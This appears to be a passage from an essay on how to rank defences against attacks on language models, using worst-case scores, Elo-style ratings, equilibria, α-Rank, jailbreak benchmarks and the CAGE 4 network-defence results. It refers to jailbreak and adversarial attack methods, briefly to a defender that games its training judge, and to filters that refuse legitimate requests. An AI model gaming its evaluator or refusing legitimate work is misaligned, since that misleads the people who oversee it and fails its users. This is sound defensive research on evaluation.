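Worst-case scoring assumes that the attacker knows which defence is in use and picks the best attack on the list. The best attack against Q succeeds 40% of the time, and the best against P 80%, so Q is the better single defence. Game theorists call this order of moves a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. *Vulnerability and Defence* (Iqbal, Honhaga and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an invented contest between drones and tanks, in which the defender commits to the plan that does best once the attacker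 has seen it and replied. Worst-case scoring suits a public product that an attacker can probe before choosing a method. Ranking attacks by their worst case favours Y, which succeeds at least 30% of the time whatever the defence, while X's success rate can fall to 20%.

A stricter worst case counts a prompt as broken if any attack on the list breaks it. If X and Y break the same prompts, Q's figure stays at 40%, but if they break entirely different ones, it rises to 60%. The table of averages doesn't show which is the case. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a benchmark of the language models that drive AI agents, normally averages over attacks but also tests a version that counts only the strongest attack in each test situation.

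A third method gives attacks and defences separate scores on one scale, so that the log-odds of success equal the attack's score minus the defence's. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to two groups, with attacks tested only against defences. It assumes that X's lead over Y is the same against every defence. In the example, X is 388 Elo points ahead of Y against P but 170 points behind it against Q. With equal numbers of trials, the fit gives P 0 points, Q 187, X 93 and Y −22. It predicts that Y succeeds against Q 23% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. Someone who used these scores to choose the stronger attack against Q would pick X, although Y succeeds more often.

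The one-scale method is attractive when many combinations have no data. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, used it for RedTeam Arena, where players try to make a model produce a target phrase. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how the system scores players, models and phrases jointly. With 50 models and 50 phrases, it needs 100 scores for them instead of one for each of the 2,500 combinations. But the method cannot represent a phrase that is unusually easy to get from one model.

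### Should the defender mix?

The equilibrium approach, which Nash averaging also uses, assumes that each side chooses its proportions without seeing the other's choice on any given attempt. If the attacker uses Y a fraction y of the time, the success rates are:

- against P: 80% − 50y
- against Q: 20% + 20y

These are equal at y = 6/7, with both rates at about 37%. If the defender uses Q a fraction q of the time, the rates are:

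- for X: 80% − 60q
- for Y: 30% + 10q

These are equal at q = 5/7, again at about 37%. Neither side can do better by changing its own proportions.

The attacker's mixture gives the attacks the same weights as the list with six variants of Y for every X. The two defences are equally good under these weights, so an equilibrium rating ties P and Q. The equilibrium also provides a way to combine the defences, which lowers the worst case from 40% with Q alone to 37%.

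That small gain depends on the attacker not knowing which defence will handle each attempt. An attacker who can find this out before choosing an attack will use X when P is active and Y when Q is active, and will succeed 51% of the time, so using Q alone would be safer. A company that distributes one version of a defence may be unable to randomise, in which case worst-case scoring is more relevant.

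### α-Rank with two populations

When attackers and defenders form separate populations, each state in the method of Omidshafiei and colleagues is a pair such as X–P, in which every attacker uses X and every defender uses P. Each state leaves one attack and one defence unused, so a mutant is equally likely to appear in either population. The probability of moving to a new state is therefore half the mutant's fixation probability.

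With α = 1 and 50 individuals in each population, the moves that improve a side's payoff have these fixation probabilities:

| from | to | who switches | gain in points | fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X–P | X–Q | defenders | 60 | 45% |
| X–Q | Y–Q | attackers | 20 | 18% |
| Y–Q | Y–P | defenders | 10 | 9.6% |
| Y–P | X–P | attackers | 50 | 39% |

Moves in the other direction are very rare, so the process goes round the circle, staying longest where the next improvement is smallest. It takes an average of 21 mutants to leave Y–Q but only about four to leave X–P. The shares change with α as follows:

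| α | X–P | X–Q | Y–Q | Y–P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.1% | 27.4% | 25.8% | 22.7% |
| 0.1 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 36.4% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 26.6% | 50.4% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

At very small α, the leading pair is X–Q, the attack and defence with the best averages. At α = 1, the populations spend half their time at Y–Q. At large α, every improvement is almost certain to spread, so all four pairs tie. An evaluator can run this sweep with *OpenSpiel* (2019), a public collection of game software whose α-Rank code handles several populations.

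The output ranks pairs of attacks and defences, but a security team usually wants to rank defences alone. Adding up the shares for each defence gives Q 77% and P 23% at α = 1, and 50% each at large α. The tie at large α is correct in the sense that neither defence is better against both attacks, but it leaves out the worst-case attack success rate, which is 80% for P and only 40% for Q. For someone who must pick a single defence, that difference matters more than how long a hypothetical population would keep each one.

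### Do real benchmarks contain such circles?

The circle in the *TeleAI-Safety* results disappears when more of the table is included. Across the 19 attacks tested on Vicuna-7b, three defences have the following records:

| defence | average attack success | highest attack success | attacks against which it is the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-LLM | 12.7% | 52% | 14 |
| Safety-Tuned | 25.2% | 61% | 3 |
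| Self-Defense | 25.4% | 69% | 2 |

LAA is the most successful attack against all three defences, and RA-LLM is the best defence against LAA. An attacker and a defender who kept switching to their best option would therefore settle on that pair. RA-LLM would be the top defence whether ranked by average, worst case, the equilibrium or α-Rank at large α. The human preference data in the previous section also had a clear winner, with cycles below it.

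Safety-Tuned and Self-Defense differ by only 0.2 points on average but by 32 points against GPTFUZZER, so the average is a poor guide for anyone who expects a particular attack.

The choice of attacks can also matter very little. *Breaking Agent Backbones* ranked models with 210 attacks and repeated the ranking with three times as many, with an equal number selected for each model, and with the strongest attacks removed before the selection. The overall ranking changed little. This may be because the models differed more in their general resistance to attack than in their particular weaknesses. But each new selection came from the same collection of attacks, so the test does not show how the ranking would change with an unfamiliar kind of attack.

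A defence's score also depends on the model it protects. *ACEA* (2026), an arena for testing attackers against defenders, ran one attacker against a simple defence that makes a single call to a language model. The attack succeeded 4.4% of the time when the defence protected GPT-4o and 63.3% when it protected the much smaller Ministral 3B. These rates are imprecise because each combination ran for thirty rounds, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large. A fair comparison of two defences uses the same protected model, because otherwise one defence may score better only because its model is stronger.

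Published results rarely meet this standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence supports no universal ranking of defences, because researchers have tested them with different models, judges, attack budgets and levels of attacker access. If such results were combined into one table, any scores calculated from it would look more precise than the evidence justifies. Elo-style scores would be especially risky because they can place two defences on one scale even when no attack has been tested against both under the same conditions.

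### One defender, two attackers

The most detailed evidence on how much the attacker matters comes from network defence. CAGE Challenge 4 simulates a company network in which a team of software agents detects and repairs intrusions. Defenders lose points for interrupted work, unavailable services and successful attacks, so scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593.

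Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the benchmark by rerunning its two main reference defenders, H-MARL and KEEP. They used the standard scripted attacker and a second one that they designed to spend more of its effort on causing damage:

| defender | standard attacker | damage-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL | −136 | −843 |
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |

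Both defenders lost about six times as many points to the second attacker as to the first, and their order did not change. These results show that scores depend on the attacker, but not that rankings do. KEEP's results against eight other scripted attackers ranged from −99 to −206, so the standard attacker was neither the easiest nor the hardest for it.

The ranking did change in a separate experiment from *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to write attack programs for the same simulator. The table includes three defenders from that paper. The one labelled GNN is a retrained version of KEEP.

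| attacker | H-MARL | MARL | GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard script | −133 | −171 | −202 |
| GPT-4o | −192 | −324 | −351 |
| untrained 7-billion-parameter model | −598 | −436 | −499 |
| the same model, trained against each defender | −850 | −1,717 | −2,084 |

H-MARL was the best of the three defenders against the standard script but the worst against the untrained small model. It was the best again when the researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender. Of the four rankings, this one is the most informative about a determined opponent, because each defender faced an attacker that had learned from attacking it. The standard script happened to produce the same order, but with much smaller differences. H-MARL led MARL by 38 points against the script and by 867 against the separately trained attackers.

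The untrained model's result still matters, because not every real attacker will train against a particular target. It also shows that a higher-quality attacker isn't always a harder test, since the small model did more damage than GPT-4o in these cases. Masukawa and colleagues attribute this to having developed their prompts around the small model.

Leaderboards don't always reflect this variation. According to Rice and colleagues, the CAGE 2 leaderboard combined results against three attackers over three episode lengths and gave confidence intervals. The CAGE 4 leaderboard page gives a single average against the standard attacker. The organisers also tested the leading teams' best agents against stealthier and more aggressive attackers, but they published those results in a paper rather than on the page.

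The CAGE 4 leaderboard also ranks some entries by score differences too small for its tests to support. The top two entries are 4.65 points apart. KEEP makes some of its choices at random, so its average over 100 episodes varies from run to run, with a standard error of about 6.3 points. When Rice and colleagues ran the same version repeatedly on the same scenarios, its averages differed by as much as 14.9 points. If the top two entries vary as much as KEEP does, the gap between them is too small to show which is better.

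### Training attackers and defenders together

Researchers can train attackers and defenders to adapt to each other instead of collecting a fixed set of attacks. Scores are then harder to interpret, because a score against a changing opponent can improve when the opponent gets worse. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, point out that a defender's training reward keeps rising after its attacker stops improving, so the reward alone isn't enough to tell whether the defender is progressing or its attacker has stalled.

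The system trains four attackers, which write code changes containing hidden weaknesses, and four defenders, which review the changes. It compares each defender with others that faced the same task and opponents, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. This improved accuracy by 2.3 points over a comparison across different tasks, where accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the rate of correctly clearing safe code.

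The system also uses Elo. Every 50 rounds, it replaces the member of a population that scores lowest on a combination of Elo results and difference from the other members. Rewarding difference makes sense because Elo alone could eliminate an unusual attack that does poorly on average but defeats the leading defence. Pahwa and colleagues found that training with a single attacker and a single defender tends to collapse onto one strategy.

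They measure progress by testing defenders against earlier opponents and an attacker that takes no part in training. On forbidden requests, their method reduced attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard, an existing filter. These figures came from a different judge than the one used in training. This guards against a defender that has merely learned to score well with the training judge, though the result still depends on the attacks in the test.

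In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of past opponents a program faces affects cycles in Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. In each round, a language model repeatedly modified programs to produce a new champion. There were 77% fewer three-way cycles among champions when each new program faced all the earlier champions, up to ten, than when it had to beat only the previous one.

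This is close to what the selection rule should produce. If every new program beat all its predecessors, there would be no cycles among the champions. A rule that required each program to beat only the one before it could easily produce a third program that loses to the first. The remaining cycles show that the process did not always find a program that beat every predecessor.

The same experiments show why a defence needs more than one test opponent. Kumar and colleagues first produced a separate program to beat each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human programs, but on average each one alone beat or tied with only 27.9%. Programs that faced a changing series of opponents became more general over the rounds.

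Core War programs all play each other, so the three-way cycles among them have no exact counterpart between attacks and defences. One practical lesson still applies, which is to keep old attacks in the test set when new ones are added. Otherwise, a developer can fix the latest weakness by reopening an earlier one, and this will look like progress in a ranking based only on recent attacks.

### The attack that is missing from the table

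The main objection to every method so far is that the strongest attack may not be in the table. Testers choose attacks before they calculate the ranking, while a real attacker can study a particular defence and devise a new attack against it. The worst case over a fixed list is only a lower bound on the true worst case, because adding an attack can raise a defence's highest attack success rate but cannot lower it.

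In the worked example, a single addition can reverse the order of the defences by both average and worst case, and it also changes the equilibrium and the α-Rank shares. Suppose a new attack, Z, succeeds 10% of the time against P and 90% against Q:

| | X and Y only | with Z added |
|---|---|---|
| average attack success | P 55%, Q 30% | P 40%, Q 50% |
| worst case | P 80%, Q 40% | P 80%, Q 90% |
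| equilibrium proportions | P 29%, Q 71% | P 50%, Q 50% |
| α-Rank at large α | P 50%, Q 50% | P 57%, Q 43% |

The equilibrium success rate rises from 37% to 50%, and the attacker stops using Y. α-Rank models an attacker who adapts only by switching between attacks already in the table, so it doesn't protect against this problem.

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends testing defences against both held-out and adaptive attacks. Held-out attacks, which the defence's developers have not seen, test whether the defence works beyond the examples used to build it. Adaptive attacks, which testers develop against the finished defence, test whether it has merely changed which attacks work. A defence could withstand the held-out attacks but fail against adaptive ones if the held-out attacks resemble those its developers used.

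In adaptive testing, each defence faces its own attacker, so its rank depends partly on how much effort went into the attack and whether it found the defence's weaknesses. A defence may rank first only because the attacker missed its weakness. Testers can make the ranking fairer by giving every attacker the same budget and running several independent searches, but no amount of testing can prove that a stronger attack does not exist.

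The number of attempts is part of the budget too. Suppose one defence always fails on the same 10% of prompts and always holds on the rest, while another fails at random on 10% of all attempts. Both have a 10% attack success rate if the tester tries each prompt once. After 20 attempts at each prompt, the first has failed on only 10% of prompts, but the second has failed at least once on about 88%. A leaderboard that allows one attempt per prompt would show a tie, even though the first defence protects much better against a persistent attacker.

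The most useful ranking of defences that will face determined opponents is therefore by the highest success rate that adaptive attackers with the same stated budget achieve against each one. This rate reflects only the damage found so far. A full table of attacks and defences is still useful because it shows which defences fail against the same attacks and which could make up for each other's weaknesses.

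### Costs and wrongful refusals

A filter that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is zero, so it ranks first by any score based only on attacks. Defenders also care about wrongful refusals, expense and delay, while attackers may not. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because one side's loss is not always the other's gain.

An operator can include such costs by setting a price. In the original example with attacks X and Y, suppose Q refuses more legitimate requests than P does, and the operator considers those refusals as bad as 20 extra percentage points of attack success. The total cost to the defender is then:

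| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| against X | 80 | 40 |
| against Y | 30 | 60 |

Q still has the better worst case, at 60 compared with 80 for P. If the penalty were above 40 points, P would have the better worst case, even though attackers would succeed more often against it. The choice between the two defences can therefore depend on the size of the penalty, which attack results cannot determine.

At equilibrium, increasing the penalty for using Q does not reduce how often the defender uses it. The defender's proportions must leave the attacker with nothing to gain by switching attacks, and the attacker's success rates have not changed, so Q's proportion stays at 5/7. The attacker's mixture does change, with Y falling from 6/7 to 4/7. Attacks still succeed 37% of the time, but the defender's total penalty rises to about 51 points. This result depends on the two mixtures being in balance, so keeping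 Q at 5/7 would be poor advice for an operator who knows that real attackers don't adjust to the penalty for refusals.

At large α, the penalty doesn't affect α-Rank's ranking until it is high enough to change which defence is better against some attack. The four pairs still tie while the penalty is below 60 points. Above that, P is the better defence against both attacks, and the whole distribution moves to X–P, where attackers succeed 80% of the time. A small change in the penalty near 60 points would therefore completely change the ranking.

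The CAGE 4 simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a machine to be restored from a clean copy, a penalty its published reward tables omit. KEEP orders about 77 restorations per episode and H-MARL about 37. Rice and colleagues calculate that the penalty accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two defenders against the standard attacker. The other 10.6 points are less than the largest difference they observed between identical versions of KEEP. Against the damage-focused attacker, the penalty makes up only 5% to 7% of either defender's loss, so its importance also depends on the attacker.

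In another of their tests, a simple rule took over much of KEEP's restoration work, using perfect information about which machines were compromised. Its restorations were correct 65% of the time, compared with 46% for KEEP, but it finished 333 points behind. It had sent hundreds of orders to agents that were already busy, and the simulator ignored these orders but still deducted points for them. When the rule sent orders only to idle agents, it carried out exactly the same actions and protected the network equally well, but without those penalties it scored roughly level with KEEP.

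It is safer to report attack success and wrongful refusals separately before combining them. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends a joint table of outcomes for this reason. If one defence is better on both measures, it ranks higher however they are weighted. Otherwise, a limit on one measure can be easier to justify than a choice of weights. Pahwa and colleagues set a maximum rate of false alarms and increase the penalty during training when a defender exceeds it. A leaderboard could similarly admit only defences that refuse fewer than a stated share of legitimate requests, then rank those by their worst case.
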